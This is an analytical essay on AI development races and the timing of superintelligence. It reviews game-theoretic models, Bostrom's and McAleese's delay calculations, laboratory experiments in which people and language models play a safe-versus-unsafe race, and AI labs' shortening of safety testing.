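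In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let two states choose a pause that removes the danger. A state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If losing control of AI would be harmful enough compared with the value of winning safely, both states pause out of self-interest. If it would be less harmful, they may need to trust each other before they pause, or the leading state may pause while the weaker one races to overtake it. Racing is hardest to avoid when the states are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing as concern about AI rises. A warning shot would help in their model because a pause by both states prevents the disaster, whereas the follower in Tan's model suffers it regardless.

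Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the loser received a large enough share of the prize, the players would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both together. In the example where D is 100, the loser would need about 45 per cent. Making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for 2D would have the same effect, but Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage from a global catastrophe.

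In Tan's account, monitoring helps only while the rival is far from being able to deploy, because a player that can verify this has time to be careful. Once the rival gets close, the same information prompts the player to rush. Giving the loser a share of the prize would weaken the reason to rush.

### Where these models part from the 2020 race

In both Han's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, firms race when the danger is low, and in a middle range they may race even though they would all prefer not to. Extra competitors make matters worse in both Han's results and the takeoff model. In the takeoff model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

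The models differ most in the prize. In Han's near race, the winner takes nearly everything, so neither sharing the damage from a setback nor copying the rival's last move makes developers act more safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead raises profits without ending the contest, and a firm that falls behind still has a business to protect. The threat to race in return therefore helps deter firms from racing, as it does in Han's distant race, where income along the way matters more than the prize.

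The models also differ on what being safe involves. In Han's model, developers gain speed by skipping precautions, so a rule that enforced precautions would make them safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can improve safety only by waiting, so a rule would have to limit their speed. The better description depends on whether companies already know how to make their next system safe.

In Han's near regime, the length of the race hardly affects the results, because a developer that always skips precautions faces the same total risk however long the race lasts. In the takeoff model, the labs can choose intermediate speeds, and the risk depends on how many months they spend at each level of capability and how much they have learned about safety by then. A 9-month period and a 36-month period therefore lead to different behaviour, even though Han's model would count both as near.

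Finally, Han's developers imitate whoever earns more, whereas the newer models identify the equilibria without showing how firms would reach one. The difference matters when progress is hidden. Suppose firms choose between always racing and pacing until they see a rival race. Applied to Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs in the example above, the even-mix test behind Han's selection threshold gives much shorter limits on the lag:

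| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium | Longest lag at which imitation favours pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.25 | No limit | 3.6 years |

At a hazard of 0.15, a one-year lag is short enough for pacing to last once both firms adopt it, but too long for imitation to favour pacing over racing.

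## Whether a later arrival is a safer one

Race models are used to study whether developers behave more safely when supremacy is far off, not whether the world is safer if superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field) arrives later. Developers who take every known precaution may still build a dangerous system if nobody has learned how to make it safe, and ten more years of research could prevent that without any change in their conduct. But developers might behave well throughout a forty-year race while everyone stays exposed to other dangers during that time. Han's model cannot show either effect, because it fixes the setback probability in advance.

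Whether a later arrival is safer also depends on why it is late. Superintelligence may prove harder to build than people expected, or governments may halt the training of new models. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a halt, and several of the arguments against delay apply only to a halt.

### State risk and step risk

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes state risk from step risk, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk, such as the risk of a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as a condition lasts. Step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese assumes that a superintelligence with the right aims would end most other threats to human survival. Delay therefore prolongs the state risks but gives researchers more time to reduce the step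 risk through alignment research, the study of how to make AI act as people intend.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. The estimates of the state risks come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk over a century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and much lower for natural disasters and natural pandemics. These risks add up to about 0.003 per cent a year.

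On these figures, each year of delay removes 1 percentage point of AI risk and adds 0.003 percentage points of state risk. After fifty years, the AI risk is gone and the state risks have added 0.15 per cent. Further delay brings no more benefit, but the state risks would take about 23,000 years to reach 50 per cent and cancel out the benefit already gained.

The best delay depends heavily on whether research keeps reducing risk at the same pace. If each year of research removes 2 per cent of the remaining AI risk, the first year still removes one percentage point, but later years remove less and less. After about 290 years, another year of research no longer reduces AI risk enough to justify the added state risk.

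Other new technologies also bring step risks. McAleese combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers that humans may create into a risk of about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. If these other risks are larger than the AI risk, or growing, McAleese thinks hurrying might be safer, since a superintelligence could help humanity through them. But comparing the totals is a poor way to choose a date, because a year's delay exposes people to only one year's share of the 8 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly, that share is about 0.09 percentage points, less than a tenth of the gain from the first year of research. Including this yearly risk shortens the 290 years to about 120, when the AI risk is still about 4 per cent.

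Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the level of the yearly risk from everything else. With McAleese's figures, the first year of research raises that chance from 50 to 51 per cent, a proportional gain of 2 per cent. An immediate launch would be better only if the other dangers exceeded 2 per cent a year, more than twenty times the rate Ord's estimates imply.

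Other risks could rise a long way during a delay, because AI that falls short of superintelligence can itself make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Delay also gives governments time to build institutions, but McAleese warns that war or conflict over a changing climate could make cooperation harder than it is now. Delay gains nothing if the extra time does not make launching superintelligence safer. *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), argues that bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged, unless the risk rises more than proportionally when people run them faster. The case for delay therefore needs an estimate of how much safer a year of research makes the launch, and McAleese's one percentage point is only a guess.

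### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. McAleese's calculation leaves these deaths out, while *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats them as the main harm of waiting. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

The analysis counts only the interests of people alive today. They have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once is better than never launching when

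(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97 per cent.

If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining AI risk each year. People die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

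(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g).

The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

| AI risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is at or below | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
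| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays occur only when the initial risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace. If research is slow, people die waiting for small improvements, and if it is fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to accept.

McAleese's figures lead to opposite conclusions about waiting in the two frameworks. If the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by one percentage point a year, waiting fifty years raises humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from 50 to 99.8 per cent. But by Bostrom's measure, an immediate launch gives people alive today an average of 700 more years of life, and a launch after fifty years gives them about 430, because seven in ten of them would die before it. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from what is lost in each year of waiting, which is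 2.5 per cent of the people alive in Bostrom's model and 0.003 per cent of humanity's chances in McAleese's.

The best delay also depends on several of Bostrom's other assumptions. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls back to zero. Better medicine developed without superintelligence would make waiting less dangerous. If the rate of age-related decline fell by 90 per cent within five years, fifty years of waiting would carry a smaller risk of death than ten years do now.

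The most serious objection is that people care about more than their own survival. Bostrom accepts that the analysis leaves out future generations, and showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if they make humanity's survival more likely. In a reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, even this modest concern for future people lengthens the delay given by Bostrom's formulas from 9.4 years to about 20, and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent.

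### Safety research that needs capable systems

Bostrom's basic model and McAleese both assume that a year of safety research is worth about the same whenever it happens, or at least that its value does not depend on the AI available to researchers. Supporters of speed dispute this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument in *Against racing to AGI*, though they reject the race it supports. According to the argument, researchers find it hard to tell whether results from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and strong systems can also do alignment research themselves. If most progress comes from studying or using strong systems, slowing AI down also slows alignment research, and the delay gains little.

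Bostrom builds this idea into a second model, which separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly, and they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that.

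If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls to 39 per cent over the five years before AGI, and a pause of 1.3 years then lowers it to 20 per cent. The short pause therefore reduces the risk more than the five years before it. Bostrom finds that this length of pause is best for people alive today. If they could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best to skip the five years, build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. AGI would launch five years sooner, but the risk at launch would be 26 per cent instead of 20.

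The plan works only if developers can stop when they get there. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so the leader might have to deploy before the 1.3 years were over. A longer pause would need rivals to stop too, and Fudenberg and Koh's models of pacing show that self-interest sustains that only under some conditions. If the pause failed altogether in this scenario, developers who had hurried would launch at a 50 per cent risk, compared with 39 per cent at the later date.

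Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American rush could provoke the competition that would make a pause impossible. Whether it is better to hurry to AGI therefore depends on how much faster safety research goes once the system exists, multiplied by the chance that developers will wait for the results.

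### More rivals and spare hardware

If superintelligence arrives late, more developers may be able to build it. McAleese expects that only companies or states with large budgets will be able to afford the first one, and that falling hardware prices will later let smaller teams build one too. Small teams may not be able to afford safety staff, regulators would find them harder to monitor, and an agreement would need more parties. In the worst case, anyone could create a superintelligence on a personal computer.

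More developers would probably mean more danger even if each became less eager to race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab can end up spending a smaller share of its computing power on capability as more labs enter, but each new lab adds its own hazard.

Spare hardware could also make progress sudden. If developers stop training larger models while chip makers keep producing better chips, unused computing power builds up, which researchers call a hardware overhang. If a pause lasted five years and the available computing power doubled each year, the first training run afterwards could use 32 times as much as the last one before the pause. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively, and that society would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems that steady progress would have produced. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of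 OpenAI, gave the overhang as one reason for preferring an early start followed by gradual progress.

McAleese agrees that an overhang would be harmful but doubts that hurrying is the right answer. If well-funded labs buy hardware quickly enough to stay ahead of everyone else, they may bring superintelligence forward and leave less time for alignment research. McAleese would rather slow hardware progress as well, which would push the date back while keeping the number of capable developers small. This would be difficult because chip makers have strong reasons to keep improving their products. It would be easier for companies that rent out computing power to refuse large amounts of it to customers they don't trust.

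Limits on hardware would not stop algorithms from improving, and better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. The size of the jump after a pause depends on how much growth in hardware and algorithms continues during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows with a model that this growth also makes a pause harder to maintain.

### When more resources make AGI both earlier and safer

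Whether giving developers less hardware is safer depends on how many firms are racing, according to a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which firms split their resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes "doom", an existential catastrophe, less likely once AGI arrives if there are few firms, but more likely if there are many. The effect reverses at a critical number of firms, above which AGI has a negative expected value for the firms racing to build it.

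A simplified example shows why there is such a number. Suppose the winner gets 100 if AGI turns out safe, doom costs every firm 100, and the chance of doom is 20 per cent. If n equal firms race, each one can expect

0.8 × 100/n − 0.2 × 100.

This comes to about 7 each with three firms, zero with four, and −4 with five. Adding firms divides the prize among more contenders, but every firm still bears the full loss from doom.

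Five firms would nevertheless keep racing. If one dropped out and the other four carried on with the same chance of doom, its expected payoff would fall from −4 to −20. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's three authors, explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

If firms care more about the near future than the distant one, extra resources raise the share they spend on safety when AGI has a positive expected value and lower it when the expected value is negative. When it is positive, firms want speed both to beat their rivals and to get the benefits sooner. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so firms have less reason to hurry for the benefits and put a larger share into safety. When the expected value is negative, firms would like to postpone AGI, so they spend less on speed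 than they otherwise would. Extra resources shorten the delay they can gain by holding back, so they hold back less. They still want to beat their rivals, and the share they spend on speed rises.

Below the critical number, AGI can therefore be safer if it arrives earlier. A limit on computing power would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability. In the model, a government project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more cautious.

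This advice depends on a reliable estimate of the critical number of firms. In the example, doubling the loss from doom to 200 per firm would lower that number from four to two, so more resources would make three firms more dangerous instead of safer. The safety gain in the model also applies only to the risk once AGI arrives. An earlier arrival leaves universities and governments less time for safety research, and that loss could outweigh the safety the firms add.

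### Waiting to learn while a rival catches up

States may face the same choice between deploying a technology now and waiting until they know how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, one ahead of the other, racing for a technology that could harm both. A state that waits can learn how to reduce the danger.

If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the states are highly hostile and the trailing state is capable, it uses the technology even while behind, because it has more to fear from its rival's lead and a better chance of closing the gap by taking a risk.

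More time in such a race lets both states learn to reduce the danger, but it may also let the laggard become capable enough to gamble. The second effect would be especially likely if the delay applied only to the leader.

Tan gives a reason to doubt that states would use the time to learn at all, since a state that waits can still be harmed by a rival's disaster. But Tan also finds that the gap between what is best for the states and what is best for society narrows as safety research nears completion. More time would then be useful if both states stayed patient until the research was nearly finished. Whether they would depends on how much worse each thinks it would be to lose the race than to share in a disaster.

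## Experiments with people and language models

The developers in Han's race model copy whoever earns more, but real people may not behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore had paid participants play a version of the race. Both later joined a larger team that had language models play the same game. All of these races were short, so the evidence on how length affects play comes from other laboratory games, in which players decide whether to cooperate or how much to invest but make no choice about safety.

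### A short race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which gives an average of nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten.

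The payoffs in each round match the 2020 model, with an income of 4, a cost of 1 for precautions, a speed advantage of 1.5 and no detection. Whoever had taken the most steps by the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and participants who tied split it.

A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to how often the winner had moved unsafely, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always done so.

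Over nine rounds, the prize is worth about 11 per round, while nobody can earn more than 2.4 from the round itself. This is a near race, but a milder one than the 2020 example, because the prize per round is about three times the round income rather than 25 times. Every group played under the same rule about the game's length, so the results can't show whether people would act more safely if supremacy were distant.

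Unsafe moves also don't end this race any sooner, so a pair gains little if both participants make them. Two participants who always move safely earn 59 each on average, compared with 68 before any setback if they always move unsafely. Including the risk of a setback reduces the 68 to 61 at 10 per cent risk, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. The collective threshold, above which a pair earns more by staying safe, is 13 per cent, so both participants in the 60 and 90 per cent groups would have done much better by staying safe.

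### Two failed predictions

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to move safely more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to predict how often they moved unsafely. The researchers measured these attitudes beforehand by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles.

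Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe move 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose the unsafe move.

The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, where the figure was 64.0 per cent. This is significantly higher than in the other two groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk and allow for the influence that members of a pair have on each other. The groups were also not closely matched. The researchers ran them on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

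The evolutionary model had predicted a much sharper response to risk. If imitation strongly favours whatever earns more, about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of moves should be unsafe at the three levels of risk. To fit the data, the researchers had to make imitation almost random, so that people copy a strategy that earns 50 more only 62 per cent of the time. With that much noise, the model predicts a mixture of strategies at every level of risk, so a rough match with human behaviour is weak evidence for the model.

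Lack of practice may explain part of the failure. Each participant raced only once, while the model describes a population that has had many chances to copy what works.

### Responses to the rival

After the two predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings need confirmation with new data. The table gives the main results of their fullest regression. A positive coefficient means higher odds of an unsafe move.

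| Circumstance | Coefficient | p-value | Odds of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe (own last move safe, positions about level) | 0.607 | 0.002 | 1.8 times as high |
| One step further ahead (both last moves safe) | −0.296 | 0.048 | 26 per cent lower |
| Own first move was unsafe | 0.217 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 | 1.2 times as high |

The first coefficient means that a participant who would move unsafely half the time after a safe move by the rival would do so about 65 per cent of the time after an unsafe one. The rival's last move is a significant predictor in every version of this regression. But in the type of model that the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own general tendency to be unsafe, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is just short of significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to the last move may therefore reflect what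 had happened earlier between the two participants.

The effect of falling behind gives the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weaker. The coefficient is significant only if the regression includes the participant's first move. Without it, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). The coefficient also applies only to rounds that follow two safe moves. After a participant's own unsafe move, the coefficients sum to a positive number, so participants who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. In a simpler regression with one effect of position for all situations, that effect is close to zero.

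Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting any of these figures as causal effects. Each move depends on the whole history of the race, including things the regression leaves out. Even the fullest version of the regression accounts for little of the variation in what people did.

### A rule that protects the loser

The setback rule could also explain why people who are behind take risks. An unsafe move adds 1.4 to a round's earnings whatever the rival does, and only a participant who wins or ties can suffer a setback. Someone who expects to lose can therefore collect the extra income without endangering the whole prize, which a likely winner would have to do. Participants who understood this would take more risks when behind even if they did not fear losing.

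When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a participant can earn more on average by losing the race than by winning it. Against an Always Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe participant finishes half a step behind, keeps about 17 on average and faces no setback. The rival wins the prize but has a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, so it earns only about 12 on average. In this group, Conditionally Safe earns more than Always Unsafe whichever of the two the rival plays, yet participants chose the unsafe move more than half the time.

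A real company that loses a race can still have an accident. An experiment in which losers also faced setbacks might find that those who are behind take less risk.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. It was between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models, and 56 per cent for people.

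The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the percentage of unsafe moves for the five models with published rates at each risk level, and for people from the second round on.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
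| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most strongly to risk, acting unsafely in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This is close to what the evolutionary model predicts at those two levels.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues wrote a comprehension test but ran it only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of a race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. A player with those weaknesses can make a plausible series of moves without weighing the prize against the risk. The seven models may do better.

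Wording had a large effect on play. When Pham and colleagues told a model that its company's executive liked taking risks instead of avoiding them, the share of unsafe moves rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played. In another test, the team replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. The stories changed the moves when P stood for safe but had no effect when Q did, although the game was the same.

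A model's average can also resemble the human one even when the model plays differently. The team sorted the first five rounds of every player's race into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. The unsafe share was 16, 27 and 22 per cent for GPT-5-nano, and 84, 87 and 84 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Han's model suggests that the share should rise steadily with the number of competitors, but it did not for either language model. This is a poor test, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

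These results describe particular models under particular instructions. A company's safety decisions involve managers, investors, customers and the law, none of which the experiment represented. The races were also as short as those played by people.

### Known and unknown endings

Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) varied the length of a prisoner's dilemma rather than a race. For money, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played one game with each of a series of partners. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the pair would continue. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, which gives an average of one, two or four rounds. In the other sessions, students played exactly one, two or four rounds and knew this in advance. Any difference between games of the same average length must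 come from knowing when the game would end.

After playing a few partners, students cooperated 9 per cent of the time in single-round games with the die, about 27 per cent when the chance of another round was one half, and about 37 per cent when it was three quarters. The table compares the two kinds of four-round game.

| Percentage who cooperated | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
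| Four rounds on average, end unknown | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Exactly four rounds, end known | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

When students knew a game would last four rounds, they cooperated about as rarely in the last round as in a single-round game. They had already cooperated less in the first round, apparently because they expected cooperation to break down at the end. A known finishing date might harm safety in an AI race in the same way, even if the date were no closer than developers had thought. Forecasts of AI supremacy are too uncertain to set a fixed last round, so the games in which a die roll decided when play ended are the better comparison.

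Dal Bó also compared two versions of the game with slightly different payoffs. When the chance of another round was one half, self-interest could sustain mutual cooperation in only one of them. Both students cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds in that version and 3 per cent in the other. In a later experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Where self-interest could not sustain cooperation, cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience. Developers who start a near race with good intentions might therefore abandon them after a few races, though there may not be that many races.

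### Length or the value of cooperation

A longer game gives players more time to retaliate and makes cooperation more valuable, because they collect its benefits more often. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) separated this second effect from length itself in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Students at New York University played games of either four or eight rounds and knew in advance when each would end. In the "easy" version, a player had less to gain by defecting and less to lose by being the only one to cooperate than in the "difficult" version. Each student played the same kind of game 20 or 30 times with changing partners.

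For each game, the researchers worked out how likely a partner must be to cooperate before cooperation pays. They considered only two strategies, one that always defects and one that cooperates until somebody defects. If H is the number of rounds, g the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector, both measured in units of the benefit from mutual cooperation, the two strategies earn the same when the chance that the partner is a cooperator equals

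l / (H − 1 + l − g).

In the easy game, g is 1 and l is 1.42, so the required chance is 42 per cent with four rounds and 19 per cent with eight. The even-mix test behind Han's selection threshold uses the same logic, favouring the cooperative strategy whenever the required chance is below 50 per cent.

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the difficult game with eight rounds would require the same chance as the easy game with four. The rates of first-round cooperation in these two games were statistically indistinguishable, at between 40 and 60 per cent for most of the experiment, whereas students should have cooperated more in the game with eight rounds if length mattered for its own sake. First-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 per cent in the easy game with eight rounds and declined in the difficult game with four.

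This supports an important feature of the race model, in which length matters almost entirely because it changes the prize per round.

In the easy game with eight rounds, students learned with experience to cooperate early on, but also to defect before their partner did. Cooperation therefore broke down gradually earlier, starting from the last round, but the breakdown had still not reached the first round by the thirtieth game. Developers in a long race might similarly act safely for most of it and become reckless as the finish approaches. Han's model can't produce this pattern, because its developers always expect the same number of further rounds.

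However, retaliation is weaker in the race than in these games. In the first of Dal Bó's games, two cooperators earn 65 points each, while a defector earns 100 until the partner retaliates and 35 after that. In the race, an unsafe developer facing retaliation still takes in twice as much per round, apart from the prize, as it would if both had stayed safe. It ends up worse off only if the setback probability is above the distant race's collective threshold of one half. Safety in a distant race may therefore be less likely than laboratory success with the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

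### Effort in patent races

Patent-race experiments have a finish and a prize, as an AI race does, but they measure how hard people try to win, not how carefully they work. In *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), David Zizzo used one to test a theory of how firms invest at different stages of a race. Tied competitors invested more when they were nearer the end, which fits the idea that pressure grows as the prize comes closer. But Zizzo cautioned that investment tended to rise with progress in general, for reasons the theory did not explain. Contrary to the theory, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind.

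In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) directly varied the distance to the finish. Randomly matched players invested in research until one of them reached a target, with no fixed last round. Some players started level and others started ahead or behind. Players put in the most effort when they were level, less when they were ahead and the least when they were behind. Play also moved closer to the theoretical prediction in the second half of each session, which is another reason to be careful with experiments in which people race only once.

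Followers in patent races invest little, while people take more risks when they fall behind. These findings are compatible because investment costs a follower money that it will probably not recover, while an unsafe move in the AI race raises its income immediately. A struggling company might likewise spend less on research and still release a product with less testing. Patent races therefore suggest when competition is most intense, but not whether companies respond by working harder or by skipping precautions.

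### An experiment that varies the length

Fernández Domingos and Han call for experiments with longer horizons. No published experiment appears to have varied the length of a race in which players choose between safe and unsafe development.

Two groups would be enough for a first test. Both could use the existing round payoffs, prize of 100 and maximum setback risk of 60 per cent. One group would play races of at least five rounds, as before, and the other would play races of at least 116 rounds. In both groups, a race would have a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the minimum onwards, so the longer races would last 120 rounds on average. The setback should be able to affect losers as well as winners.

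With these rules, the average earnings for a whole race would be roughly:

| | 9 rounds | 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prize per round | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Conditionally Safe against its own kind | 59 | 170 |
| Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe | 8 | 97 |
| Always Unsafe against Conditionally Safe | 47 | 136 |
| Always Unsafe against its own kind | 27 | 116 |
| Conditionally Safe against an even mix of the two | 33 | 133 |
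| Always Unsafe against an even mix of the two | 37 | 126 |

Imitation should favour unsafe development in the short race and safe development in the long one. The margins are small and people's choices are noisy, so a real study might need larger margins. If precautions cost half as much and the maximum risk were 50 per cent, Always Unsafe would lead 47 to 37 in the short race, and Conditionally Safe would lead 175 to 158 in the long one.

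The researchers would have to assign people to the two groups at random and at the same time. They would also have to pay less per point in the long race, so that both groups played for similar sums. Participants would need to race more than once, since in Dal Bó's experiment cooperation in single-round games fell from 26 per cent with the first partner to 5 per cent with the tenth. Repeating even long races is practical, since Embrey and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour and a half on average and some contained 240 rounds, enough for two races of 120.

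A third group could show why length matters. Its races would last nine rounds on average and have a prize of 7.5, the same prize per round as the long race. If the model is right, these participants should act about as safely as those in the long race. If they took as many risks as people in the ordinary short race, repeated contact between rivals would explain why the long race is safer, and a smaller prize would not substitute for more time.

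## How AI developers behaved as the expected date drew closer

Outside the laboratory, the expected end of the AI race moved closer between 2023 and December 2026, both because time passed and because forecasters moved their dates earlier. By the summer of 2026, the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. If developers become careless when they expect the race to end soon, their safety work should have weakened over this period.

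Before the middle of 2026, AI companies shortened safety tests and qualified or withdrew safety promises. After that, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training and called for limits on the whole industry. Much besides the expected date changed in those years, so the order of events can suggest causes but can't establish them.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Complaints that competition was crowding out safety work predate the latest forecasts. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and his colleagues had decided that releasing products to many people was the best way to reach a safe future, because people could get used to the technology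 and expose its flaws quickly.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it updated the same month. It wrote that it could now release better models more often than ever because advances in reasoning improved them with less extra training. It therefore wanted tests that suited a faster schedule, with occasional deeper checks. It also wrote that its models had so far been too limited to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. If so, testing those models quickly sacrificed little safety. But OpenAI was speeding up its tests while expecting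 its next systems to be capable of severe harm, which would make a missed danger more serious.

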